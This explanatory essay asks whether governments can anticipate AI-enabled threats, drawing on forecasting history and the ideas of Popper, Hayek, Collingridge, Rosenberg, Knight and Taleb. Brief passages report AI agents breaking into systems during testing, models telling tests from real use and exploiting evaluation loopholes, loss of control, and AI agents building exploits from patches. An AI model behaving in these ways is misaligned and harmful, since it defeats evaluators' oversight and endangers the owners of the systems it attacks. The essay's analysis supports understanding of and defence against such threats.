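# Can governments anticipate and defend against AI-enabled threats?

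## What is an AI-enabled threat, and what does it mean to anticipate one?

An AI-enabled threat is an attack that artificial intelligence (AI) makes possible, cheaper, faster or larger. The term covers attacks in which people direct the AI and those in which an AI system acts without their instruction. These threats concern governments because citizens expect the state to warn them of attacks and protect them, while AI is changing how quickly attackers can work and how much skill they need. Whether governments can keep up depends partly on whether they are expected to predict when an attack will happen, recognize the general danger, or be able to cope with whatever attacks occur.

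Cyber attacks are the plainest example. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, describes one in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack, reportedly getting into devices with passwords stolen in earlier incidents. The devices had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication (a second check, such as a code sent to a phone). The method was old, but AI apparently let an unskilled person use it on a large scale.

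In biology, the worry is about what AI models are capable of, and the evidence comes from testing them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several AI companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because pre-release testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. This is weaker evidence than a demonstration that the models do provide such help, and governments have to decide how much to spend in response.

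One lethal example is a small Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026. Human operators chose the general area and software chose the strike point, according to the weapons specialist Amy McAuliffe in *Lethal algorithms*. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that investigators found commercially available Nvidia minicomputers and no communication antennas in the wreckage from this and other strikes. Defenders can't stop a drone by jamming its radio link if it doesn't need one. In UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), the military analyst Rob Lee says AI-equipped drones are being used against both Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv, but that their automatic target recognition is still imperfect and often makes mistakes.

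### People who use AI, and AI that acts without instruction

Bengio and colleagues separate malicious use, in which someone intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm, from malfunction, in which a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended. Malfunction includes loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. A malfunction can now take the form of an attack because of AI agents, which the GAO describes as systems that carry out complex tasks on their own and make decisions as conditions change. An agent might break into a computer because a criminal told it to. It might also do so because breaking in helped it finish another task, and in 2026 AI agents did break into real systems during testing.

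An autonomous system can still be following human instructions. The Zaporizhzhia drone chose its own strike point, but people armed it and sent it towards a city, so it belongs with the attacks that people direct. Cyber attacks with no "human in the loop", meaning that nobody approves the individual steps, usually belong there too, because somebody started the system and chose what it should look for.

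When a hostile government or criminal group uses AI, intelligence officers and police know how to look for traces of its intentions, such as purchases, recruits and messages. An AI system that acts without instruction has no hostile sponsor to watch, so the best chance of early warning comes from tests that developers and outside evaluators run before release. Those tests have become harder to rely on. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities.

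### Models, flaws and fixes

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its developer usually keeps it on company-controlled servers and sells access, so it can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has released its parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. The developer cannot recall a downloaded copy or supervise its use. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), users can trivially disable external safeguards on these models, such as content filters, and advanced open-weight models tend to trail the frontier by only several months. That gap gives governments a crude warning, because when a frontier model shows a dangerous ability, they can expect an open-weight model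 with removable safeguards to show it before long.

Several older terms come from software security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use, and an exploit is code or a method for using it. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. NIST, the US standards institute, calls a patch a "repair job", an immediate fix that developers often replace with a better one in the next release. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch yet. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre explains in its *Rarangi kupu Glossary* that the name refers to the number of days developers and defenders have known about the problem.

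A patch protects only the computers on which it is installed. Attackers can compare the software before and after the change to work out where the flaw was, then attack everyone who has not yet updated. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google's threat analysts found a server on which a group of AI agents compared the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it.

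Defenders can use the same skill to find flaws in their own code first. Which side gains more is a question about the offence–defence balance, meaning the resources needed to attack successfully compared with those needed to prevent or absorb the attack.

### Four types of technological surprise

Technological surprise is harm or disadvantage caused by failing to expect a technology, its timing or its use. The US Defense Intelligence Agency sorts such surprises into four types. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, repeat the list in *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study of Army research.

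The rarest type is a major breakthrough in science or engineering. In the 1970s the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for risky research, began a secret programme to build aircraft that could evade Soviet radar. The resulting F-117 played a decisive part in the 1991 Gulf War. Its design drew on pioneering work by a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, so a country can evidently have the relevant science and still fail to foresee how a rival will use it.

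Surprise can also come from a rival's secret. Germany trusted its Enigma machine to encrypt radio messages in the Second World War, and Britain broke the code with the help of an early computing machine, the Bombe. Code-breaking was familiar, but Germany did not expect that Britain had succeeded, and Britain used the intelligence sparingly to keep Germany from finding out. Britain did not declassify the Bombe until the mid-1970s.

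Sometimes everyone knows about a technology, but one side advances faster than the other expects. Britain and Germany both had radar during the Second World War, but according to the National Academies, British radar had better range and accuracy. That helped the Royal Air Force make the most of its limited number of aircraft in the Battle of Britain.

The remaining type is a new use of known tools. When Germany invaded France in 1940, it did not yet have the heavy tanks it later became famous for. It grouped its existing tanks into Panzer divisions, supported them with mechanised infantry and aircraft, and concentrated them against weak points in the French line.

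The cyber and drone attacks described above look more like the Panzer divisions than the stealth aircraft. Google's analysts, quoted by Help Net Security, wrote that the mechanics of the intrusions they studied "remain the same" and that the new difficulty comes from speed and scale. The Zaporizhzhia drone ran on a commercially available computer. A warning service that watched only laboratories for breakthroughs would miss such attacks, because what is new is how people use products they can already buy. Research spending may not close this gap either. The National Academies committee thought it particularly suited to breakthroughs and unexpectedly fast progress, and did not include new uses of known tools.

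### Surprise depends on who is surprised

Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, define a strategic technological surprise as a technology-related development that unexpectedly overturns "core planning assumptions", changes a strategic domain and therefore requires a major response. The surprise may concern a technology's emergence, timing, application, spread or consequences. This definition extends beyond the battlefield and is wider than the Defense Intelligence Agency's list, because it can include surprises that no enemy planned, such as the speed at which ordinary people adopt a tool.

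They add that the surprised party must be a decision maker responsible for policy on the matter. Their main example is the R1 model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. It shocked US policymakers, who had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale, but not most AI researchers. Academic papers, patents and commercial activity had shown Chinese progress in real time.

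Langan Riekhof and Lin attribute the shock to officials' lack of frequent contact with the researchers who had a more accurate picture. They also see a failure of imagination. Outside observers did not consider that Chinese engineers might respond to US export controls on the best chips by tailoring their software closely to the hardware they had.

Strategic warning is notice of a possible threat given early enough for a government to prepare, so it has to reach somebody with the power to act on it. The National Academies compare monitoring technical advances to a smoke alarm, which gives people time before the full force of the shock. The government doesn't gain that time if the warning reaches only researchers.

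Langan Riekhof and Lin acknowledge that, under the Hoover definition, whether a surprise counts as strategic depends partly on how policymakers choose to react. A government that ignored a serious development could claim that it had suffered no strategic surprise, even though the damage might be just as great. Judging whether governments protect people therefore requires considering the harm as well as the reaction.

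### Three meanings of "anticipate"

Anticipating a threat, in the most demanding sense, means naming a capability and the date by which someone will have it. US intelligence knew in the 1940s that the Soviet Union was working on an atomic bomb, but the Soviet test came in August 1949, years earlier than officials had estimated. Langan Riekhof and Lin count the shock among the influences that pushed the United States towards thermonuclear weapons.

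A government can also recognise a class of threat without predicting when it will arrive. Many people believe that quantum computers will eventually break the encryption that now protects secret messages, and that only the timing is uncertain. An agency that accepts this can start working out now which of its secrets a rival could then read.

The third meaning is to keep capacity ready for threats that nobody has named. This capacity includes expert teams, rehearsed response plans and trusted channels for reaching the public. Langan Riekhof and Lin borrow a line from the investor Warren Buffett: "Predicting rain doesn't count; building arks does." The aim is resilience, the ability to keep essential services running during an attack and to restore them afterwards. No capacity is useful against every threat, so even this kind of preparation rests on a rough guess about the trouble to come.

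A dated forecast about AI that finds software flaws might have named the month in which an attacker would first use a zero-day exploit developed with AI. In May 2026, Google announced in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that it had identified what it believed to be such a case. The attacker had planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that.

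Even after the event, a forecast would be hard to score. Google stated only a belief about AI's role, and the first case detected may not be the first that occurred. Google did not find until November that attackers had automated both the discovery and the use of flaws, with no human in the loop. A forecaster would have had to specify which of these capabilities the predicted date referred to.

Recognising the class of threat is easier. In May 2026 Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that AI in skilled hands was making attackers more likely to find and exploit vulnerabilities at scale, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. Computer Weekly quotes him urging all organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software updates to fix newly disclosed flaws. Organisations could act on this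 without knowing the date, by immediately checking how quickly they could install updates. But the warning came in the same month as Google's announcement, when at least one attacker apparently already had the capability, so it gave more notice of the patching than of the first attacks.

Ready capacity would have helped without any forecast. A second identity check would probably have blocked much of the February 2026 password attack, whether or not the attacker had AI. Capacity also helps with problems that forecasters overlook. In October 2026, official patches came out for two flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language for websites. Help Net Security reports that hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work then appeared online, and that security specialists had to check each one. It describes a flood of such AI-generated code. Someone who had forecast only whether AI could write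 working exploits would have had little reason to plan for a mass of broken ones, but skilled staff with time to spare could deal with either.

So a government may anticipate threats well in one sense and badly in another. The date of a threat is hard to predict because it depends on research results, secret projects and attackers' choices. Its class is easier to predict, partly because a warning can be so broad that almost any event would confirm it. An official drawing up a budget learns little from such a warning, for example that AI will help hackers. Forecasts do not show how ready a government is, which becomes clear partly in exercises and fully only in real attacks.

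Knowing about a threat also doesn't by itself make a government ready for it. During the Second World War, German scientists understood chaff, the metallic material that aircraft drop to confuse radar, and had tested a similar weapon. Germany abandoned the work because it feared that Britain would learn of it and develop a countermeasure. Britain developed chaff anyway, and the historian Michael Handel, whom the National Academies quote, argued that the decision to stop led Germany to lose its defensive battle in the air.

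## Why might a government be unable to foresee technological change?

German scientists understood chaff before their leaders abandoned it, but several philosophers and economists have argued that governments often know much less about the technologies that will matter to them. They describe different obstacles, so a government that cannot predict when a new capability will arrive may still be able to recognise the general danger or prepare for it.

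### Can anyone predict a discovery?

The philosopher Karl Popper made the most sweeping case in the 1957 preface to his book *The Poverty of Historicism*. He was attacking thinkers, such as Karl Marx, who believed they had found laws of history and could work out which stage of society would come next. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the reasoning in five steps:

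1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicism, the search for such a theory, therefore fails.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper thought this step was convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* uses the internet as an example. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood how the internet would work, that knowledge would have existed in 1957 and would not have been a future discovery. Popper accepted that this was not a logical proof, and he separately developed a formal one, which he said showed that no scientific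 predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

McDonough illustrates the problem with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth and limited resources would cause mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about producing food and controlling population.

Popper limited his argument to predictions that depend on how knowledge will grow. He allowed predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. Many questions about AI-enabled threats do not depend on future knowledge. For example, an attacker needs no new science to use an existing AI model against computers with weak passwords, so an official does not have to foresee new discoveries to predict the result.

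Forecasters can sometimes predict a technology's progress without knowing how engineers will achieve it. Computer chips, for example, improved for decades along what the economist Luc Soete, in a comment printed with Rosenberg's *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, calls a relatively straightforward engineering path. A forecaster could extend that trend to estimate how many transistors a future chip would hold. Popper argues in his book that a trend is not a law and lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. But he permitted conditional predictions, such as a forecast that chips will keep improving if investment and engineering progress continue. Such a forecast can still be wrong if an unforeseen discovery breaks the trend or speeds it up.

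Popper's argument is also weaker when someone else has already made part of the discovery. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that a gas turbine for aircraft was impractical because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with slightly over one pound for existing piston engines. Within a year, as Rosenberg recounts, the British were running a gas turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. Popper's argument does not excuse the committee's error, because much of the knowledge the committee lacked already existed in Britain, and a government can try to find out what engineers in other countries know.

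A person can also expect someone to solve a problem without knowing the solution. For example, people can believe that quantum computers will eventually break today's encryption without knowing how to build one. The internet example fails to distinguish between expecting a solution and knowing what it is.

Popper's formal proof is also narrower than it first seems, because it concerns only a predictor's own future results. It does not directly cover a ministry forecasting what a company's laboratory will achieve. Popper extended the conclusion to whole societies, arguing that they cannot predict their own future knowledge, but one part of a society may still foresee a little more than the rest.

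Popper's argument therefore rules out predicting when a capability will arrive if it requires a discovery nobody has made. It also rules out recognising a class of threat that depends on unknown science. Officials can still recognise dangers that existing knowledge is enough to describe, and the argument does not rule out keeping expert teams and response plans ready.

A prediction can also fail because people act on it. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx's published account of capitalism's faults and change their practices to prevent the revolution he predicted. A government that warns of an attack hopes people will respond by preventing it, so an accurate warning may later look like a failed forecast.

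### Scattered knowledge

A government may lack relevant knowledge that somebody else already has. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that the facts a central authority would need to plan an economy exist only as incomplete and often contradictory pieces in the minds of separate people. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is standing idle. This knowledge is useful only if the person who has it makes the decisions that depend on it or actively helps to make them.

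Collecting more statistics would not solve the problem, because officials compile them by lumping together things that differ in location, quality and other details, and the right decision may depend on those details. Circumstances also keep changing. Hayek concluded that decisions must be left to the "man on the spot", who needs only a little information from elsewhere. Prices can supply it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users economise without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

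In a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), Hayek argued that some knowledge consists of skills that people could not describe in detail or report to a government agency. Other knowledge is an ability to notice opportunities, which people can use well only once the market shows them what others want. In his view, competition brings out facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused, and it would be pointless if anyone knew the outcome in advance.

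Hayek conceded in 1945 that a body of well-chosen experts might be in the best position to command scientific knowledge, although somebody would still have to choose the experts. This leaves some hope for an office that is supposed to predict how people will use AI, because knowledge about frontier models is partly of this kind. A small number of companies train the models and test them before release, and these companies can write down the test results, the computing power they used and the cases of misuse they have found. Collecting reports from a few firms is far easier than knowing the condition of every factory in a country, and Hayek's argument gives little reason to think that a government could not collect them.

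The reports would still leave gaps. A company cannot report a capability it did not think to test for, and its engineers may have hunches about which research will succeed that are hard to put in a report. A single score for a model's hacking ability can leave out which systems the model can break into and how much help it needs, which is the kind of detail Hayek said statistics omit. A company also cannot report everything people do with its open-weight models.

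Hayek's argument applies more strongly to the targets of attacks. The staff of a hospital may know that an old scanner runs on software nobody can update, and a water company's engineers may know which pumps they can work by hand. A national agency cannot keep track of all this. Britain's "patch wave" warning seems consistent with Hayek's argument, because it passed on a little general information and left organisations to work out what it meant for their own computers.

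Because knowledge is dispersed, a central government cannot forecast particular attacks, including their targets and dates, but it can still recognise a class of threat. Hayek thought that theories of complex social systems could support "pattern predictions", which describe the general kind of outcome but not individual events. Governments can also prepare without forecasting particular attacks, but much of the capacity to respond has to be in the hospitals and water companies themselves.

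### Too early to know, too late to change

A government might learn about a technology early and still be unable to control it. The British historian of science David Collingridge described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that while a technology is new, its design is still changing and people can steer it, but they do not know enough about its possible harms to regulate it well. By the time the harms become evident, the technology is difficult to control because companies have turned it into products and many people have built their work and institutions around it.

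Over time, other technologies come to depend on a new one, so changing it means changing them as well. Collingridge called this "entrenchment."

His remedy was to make decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can repair that damage at little expense. Keeping several alternatives available also helps, because a society can then abandon one that turns out badly.

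Releasing an open-weight model is harder to correct than selling access to the same model, because nobody can reverse the release. This gives officials a reason to ask for stronger evidence beforehand. It does not settle whether a company should release one, since defenders may benefit from open-weight models too.

The dilemma describes a tendency, with exceptions both early and late in a technology's development. Testing before release can give some warning of harm, as it did with biological weapons in 2025. Late control can also work. Governments removed lead from petrol after decades of use, although the process was slow and expensive.

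The remedy works only if mistakes come to light quickly, and an intruder may stay hidden in a network for months. It also cannot undo some damage, such as deaths in an epidemic. Alternatives cost money even when nobody uses them. For example, a hospital that trains its staff to work on paper in case the computers fail is paying for two systems. People may also disagree about what counts as a mistake, especially if one group profits from a technology and another bears the harm. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* re-examines Collingridge's work in light of concerns about accountability and public engagement, which bear on who gets to decide.

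Where Collingridge's dilemma holds, governments cannot recognize early the threats that appear only once a technology is widely used. Collingridge's answer is the ability to change course after a bad decision, which is a form of ready capacity.

### The uses of an invention

Nathan Rosenberg, an economist at Stanford University, tried to explain why the effects of new technology are so hard to foresee. He was mainly interested in inventions that already worked. He thought people tend to ask whether a device will work and pay too little attention to how uncertain its uses remain once it does.

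The history of the laser shows how hard it can be to foresee what a technology will be used for. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the US telephone company, at first refused to patent it. They explained that light waves had never been important to communications, so the invention had little bearing on the company's interests. Yet the laser's greatest effect may have been on telephone calls. In 1966 the best transatlantic cable could carry 138 conversations at once. The first fibre-optic cable, which sends laser light through glass, could carry 40,000 in 1988, and cables laid in the early 1990s could carry nearly 1.5 million. Surgeons now also use the laser to repair retinas, factories use it to cut cloth, and it made the compact disc possible.

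The lawyers' view was reasonable at the time. A laser was of no particular use for telephone calls without optical fibre, and the fibre that existed in the early 1960s was not good enough. To foresee the laser's use, they would have had to predict large improvements in fibre and then imagine the two together. Rosenberg mentions an excellent book on the telecommunications industry, published as late as 1981, that did not discuss fibre optics.

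Early on, people failed to imagine how radio would be used. Guglielmo Marconi, who invented it, expected his customers to be steamship companies, newspapers and navies that wanted to send private messages where there were no wires. A future leader of the broadcasting industry could think of only one regular use for public broadcasts, Sunday sermons, because he knew of no other occasion when one person regularly addressed a mass public. David Sarnoff, a Russian immigrant with little education, saw that radio could bring news and music into every household.

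Rosenberg argues from such cases that new technologies usually arrive in a primitive state, and that their uses depend on later improvements and on other inventions that may not exist yet. Inventors are often trying to solve one narrow problem, as when British engineers built the steam engine to pump water out of mines. People also tend to think of a new technology as a supplement to the old one. Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent, for example, was titled "Improvements in Telegraphy". Finally, somebody has to work out what people want. Because none of this is visible in the device itself, even a person who understands the device perfectly may have little idea what it will lead to.

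In the late 1940s, Thomas Watson, the president of IBM, rejected the idea that there would be a large market for computers. Rosenberg partly defends him. The first electronic digital computer had 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a room more than 100 feet long, and Watson may have been right that few people would want a machine like that. But he failed to predict how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become.

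The best reply, from Soete's comment on the paper, is that historians may write about certain technologies because their effects were surprising, so a collection of surprises is weak evidence of how often forecasters fail. Rosenberg admits that his evidence is anecdotal, but says he deliberately included many of the twentieth century's most important innovations. Settling the question would require forecasts recorded in advance and later checked. Soete also doubts that all fields are equally uncertain. Research on new drugs involves a lot of trial and error, while chip designers can predict much better how their technology will develop.

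Another commentator on Rosenberg's paper, the economic historian Joel Mokyr, notes that it is possible to rule some things out. Biologists cannot predict which species will evolve, but they can be sure that a 300-pound insect would not survive. Mokyr does not count this as prediction, but ruling out impossible attacks could still free a defence ministry's money for defending against likelier ones.

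Attacks may also be easier to imagine than consumer products. Sarnoff had to foresee a demand that almost nobody had expressed, whereas officials already know that most attackers want to steal, spy, disrupt or kill. They can ask whether a new AI capability makes any of these easier. But this method probably would not have led anyone to expect the many broken exploits that followed the PHP flaws.

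Slow adoption can give governments time to catch up. Only 25 per cent of US factories used electric power in 1910, decades after the first generators, and the figure took another 20 years to reach 75 per cent. Rosenberg thought computers might follow a similar course. Soete doubted the comparison and expected computers to spread much faster. An AI model that anyone can download spreads even faster, because people can use it without rebuilding a factory.

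Uncertainty about how a technology will be used mainly prevents a government from recognizing a class of threat, at least when the threat comes from a new use of a familiar tool. It also prevents the government from predicting when that use will appear. The government can still benefit from keeping the capacity to respond ready, if that capacity is not tied to one expected kind of attack.

### Risk, uncertainty and rare events

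Rosenberg suggested that "ignorance" might be a better word than "uncertainty" for the position of people who first saw a laser, because they had no useful way to assign probabilities to its possible uses. He was drawing on a distinction that the economist Frank Knight made familiar in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), between "risk", which people can measure, and "uncertainty", which they cannot.

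Knight gives the example of a champagne producer who cannot predict which bottles will burst but loses a nearly constant share of them, and so can treat the losses as an ordinary cost of business. Someone making a decision about an entirely new product has no large group of similar cases to count. Governments face both situations. They have records of many thousands of attacks with stolen passwords, but hardly any of attacks that AI agents carried out without being instructed to.

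Forecasters can still put a number on a unique event. Many statisticians treat a probability as a degree of confidence, and we can check whether the events to which a forecaster gave a 70 per cent chance happened about 70 per cent of the time. Officials can hardly avoid such judgements. A minister who spends nothing on defence against engineered diseases is acting as if the chance of an attack were very small, and writing down an estimate at least allows other people to challenge it. But Knight is still right that such a number comes from judgement, and a single outcome cannot show whether it was correct. A forecast that gives a date for a unique event therefore cannot claim to have measured the odds. Officials can recognise a class of threat without knowing the odds, though they will find it harder to decide which class to fund.

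*The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008) also considers how much damage an event does. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former trader in complex financial products, classifies decisions by whether they depend only on an event happening or also on its size, and by whether a single case can dominate the total. If the heaviest person on Earth joined a group of 1,000 people, their combined weight would barely change, but if Bill Gates joined, he would have more wealth than the rest of the group combined. Taleb argues that statistical methods fail in the "fourth quadrant", where size matters and one case can dominate.

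One reason is a shortage of data. Taleb suggests that an analyst might need 3,000 days of records, or about eight years, to estimate the frequency of an event that occurs about once every 1,000 days. For an event that occurs once every 5,000 days, the analyst might need 15,000 days of records, or 41 years, and no government has records of attacks with modern AI that go back that far. The frequency of the rarest events is therefore the hardest to estimate, and these events may also do the most harm.

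The other reason is that extreme events have no typical size. Many people expected the First World War, Taleb writes, but nobody predicted its scale. He describes such events with a power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α). A lower value of α means that the largest events matter more. If α is greater than 1, the average of all losses above a threshold *K* is

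α*K* / (α − 1).

If the tail exponent α is 2, wars that kill more than 5 million people kill 10 million on average, about the figure Taleb gives. The average is 15 million if α is 1.5, and 55 million if it is 1.1. Analysts can't observe α directly, so they estimate it from the few large events on record. Taleb made more than 40,000 such estimates with economic data and found a typical error of more than 1, which would be too large to choose between these three averages.

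Taleb accepts that people may be able to forecast ordinary outcomes and answer yes-or-no questions about the future, such as whether an AI model will pass a particular hacking test by next December. His argument therefore defeats estimates of how much damage attackers will do with an AI capability, but not forecasts of whether AI will have that capability by a given date.

Governments also have evidence besides past data. Taleb himself praises the network scientist Albert-László Barabási for warning that New York could suffer a blackout like the one in August 2003. An expert can see that an electricity grid has too little spare capacity without knowing when it will fail. Similarly, an official who finds that 200 hospitals rely on one software supplier learns something about how large an attack could be, however few such attacks there have been.

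Taleb's main advice is to keep spare capacity, even though it looks wasteful in normal times. He also recommends limiting the largest possible loss, as a company does when it separates the parts of its network so that an intruder in one cannot reach the others. He warns against basing either measure on the worst event so far, because past losses in his data did not predict later ones. But a finance ministry cannot afford to duplicate every power station and hospital, and to choose among them it has to make the rough comparisons of danger that Taleb distrusts.

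### Are firms and markets any better?

Most of these arguments apply to companies as much as to governments. Popper's applies to any predictor, and Rosenberg's examples are largely about businesses. The telegraph company Western Union declined to buy Bell's telephone patent for $100,000. The American firms RCA and Ampex gave up on the video recorder before Japanese firms succeeded with it. Nelson (1959) found that established firms often could not see the profit in radically new inventions, so new firms had to develop them, as with radio and the jet engine. Taleb's essay is most critical of banks, which he says had just lost more than $1 trillion by betting against rare events.

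Hayek was criticising central planning by governments, but his argument also applies to large companies, because they too are run from the centre. He wrote that in any centrally run organisation, only the knowledge of its organisers and managers can affect the management's decisions. The head of an AI company may know little about what its customers, or its own junior engineers, have just discovered.

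Unlike a single company, a market does not depend on any one guess being right, because different firms can act on different guesses and those that guess badly run out of money. Rosenberg valued this variety and how quickly firms drop a failing line of research. He advised governments to spread their research money over many options and avoid championing one technology, as he thought the United States had done with nuclear power.

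Markets are good at finding new uses for technology, which is different from foreseeing them. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (Witt, 2013) separates Hayek's claim that competition uses knowledge dispersed through society from his claim that it creates new knowledge through innovation. If the second claim is true, competition between AI companies will give governments more surprises to deal with. Hayek accepted that competition is worthwhile only because its results are unpredictable. He also admitted that nobody can measure how well it uncovers unknown facts, since they would need to know the facts already. His evidence was that societies that use competition have done better than others.

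Markets can also neglect security. A company that skips a second identity check saves money, while its customers bear part of the loss if someone steals their data. *Uncertainty and the social organization of economic activity* describes how Knight, in the last two chapters of his book, considered the wider consequences of uncertainties that cause markets to fail. Taleb complained that in the banking crisis, bankers kept their earlier bonuses while the public looked likely to pay for the losses.

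Governments have some advantages. They can gather secret intelligence, require companies to report dangerous capabilities, and combine reports from rival firms that would not share them with each other. But a government usually has to choose one national policy, and it is responsible for everyone who lives under it. If ten companies try ten different defences and nine fail, the market has found one that works, but only after the customers of the other nine have suffered the attack.

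## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Rosenberg's stories about the laser and the telephone don't show how often forecasters fail. Researchers have since checked several large collections of recorded forecasts. For forecasts that look more than ten years ahead, published success rates range from 14 per cent to 76 per cent or more. Much of the difference comes from what the scorers counted as a success.

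### Weapons forecast for 2020

The 76 per cent figure comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti, two leaders of the US Army Research Laboratory. They collected forecasts from the 1990s about the technology of ground warfare in 2020. Their sources included a think-tank report, a news magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. They drew 81 statements from these sources, including one that tanks would fire laser-guided ammunition.

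Ten senior Army scientists judged the statements within their own fields. A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had completed and successfully tested such a system, put one on sale or started using one, even experimentally. Judges could give partial scores, such as 0.5 for a half-true statement. When the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best.

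The average mark was 0.76. On Kott and Perconti's two more generous measures, 66 of the 81 statements (81 per cent) scored at least half, and 72 (89 per cent) pointed to a line of research that had advanced and was still active, even if nobody had finished the system. Kott and Perconti (2025) summarised the result as "76% or better" in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, a paper for the NATO Defense College. Their numbers also allow a stricter count, in which only 59 statements (73 per cent) scored above half.

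Some forecasts from the 1990s look impressive today. Writers expected swarms of armed drones that could destroy many ground targets, and computer viruses that could reach and destroy distant machines through a network. A defence ministry that took these forecasts seriously would have had more than 20 years to prepare.

The 14 per cent figure comes from a harder test. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) studied forecasts that named a year. A forecast passed if its error was no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would pass if the event happened between 2014 and 2026. About 38 per cent of forecasts for the next ten years passed, compared with only 14 per cent of longer-range forecasts.

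Kott and Perconti scored forecasts on whether a technology had arrived by a deadline, so an early arrival did not lower the score. Fye and colleagues would have marked a forecast wrong if the technology arrived much too early. The two groups also scored different forecasts, so their treatment of timing may not explain the whole gap in the accuracy they reported. Fye and colleagues found that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend line, are best at predicting when. This fits the idea that governments can recognise a class of threat more easily than they can predict when it will arrive.

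Kott and Perconti left nuclear, chemical and biological warfare out of the military study, along with technologies that only navies or air forces use, because they and their judges were experts in ground warfare. A government therefore cannot take the 76 per cent figure as a measure of how well anyone foresees biological weapons.

### Forecasts by governments

In 1937 the US government published *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a survey of new inventions and their likely effects on society, directed by the sociologist William Ogburn. President Franklin Roosevelt took the 450,000-word document on a weekend cruise, according to Time's *Whither Technology?*.

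Ogburn's committee picked out 13 inventions that it wanted planners to study immediately. Television, air conditioning, plastics, synthetic rubber and the mechanical cotton picker later changed how Americans lived and worked. So did fax, though offices did not adopt it widely for another 40 years or more. Petrol made from coal and "tray agriculture" (growing crops in trays without soil) never became very important in the United States.

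The committee did not foresee nuclear weapons, antibiotics, radar, the jet engine or the electronic computer, all of which were working within about ten years. Popper's argument that nobody can predict a future discovery excuses its failure to foresee nuclear weapons, since physicists did not discover nuclear fission until December 1938, but it is a poor excuse for some of the others. Alexander Fleming had discovered penicillin in 1928. Britain was already building radar stations, though in secret, and Frank Whittle ran a jet engine there two months before the American report came out.

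The committee also thought that governments would usually have plenty of time. It estimated that an invention takes about 30 years on average to go from its origins to its effects on society. But the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima less than seven years after the discovery of fission.

The US Army Air Forces had better access to secret work when they tried to forecast technology in 1944. Their commander, General Henry Arnold, asked Theodore von Kármán, an aeronautics expert at the California Institute of Technology, to survey the science that would shape air power in the coming decades. Von Kármán's group inspected German laboratories, brought back equipment and questioned captured scientists. It delivered an interim report in August 1945 and the first volume of the main study, *Toward New Horizons*, that December.

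*Harnessing the Genie* (Gorn, 1988), an official Air Force history, lists the main predictions in the interim report. Von Kármán expected aircraft far faster than sound, unmanned weapons with ranges of thousands of miles, homing missiles, and flight in any weather. These were good forecasts. He also had great faith in nuclear-powered aircraft, which he thought might have unlimited range. The United States spent about $1 billion trying to develop them before cancelling the program in 1961. Daso, in *New World Vistas*, adds that the group did not foresee how much computers would matter to the Air Force, although few people at the time saw much need for them.

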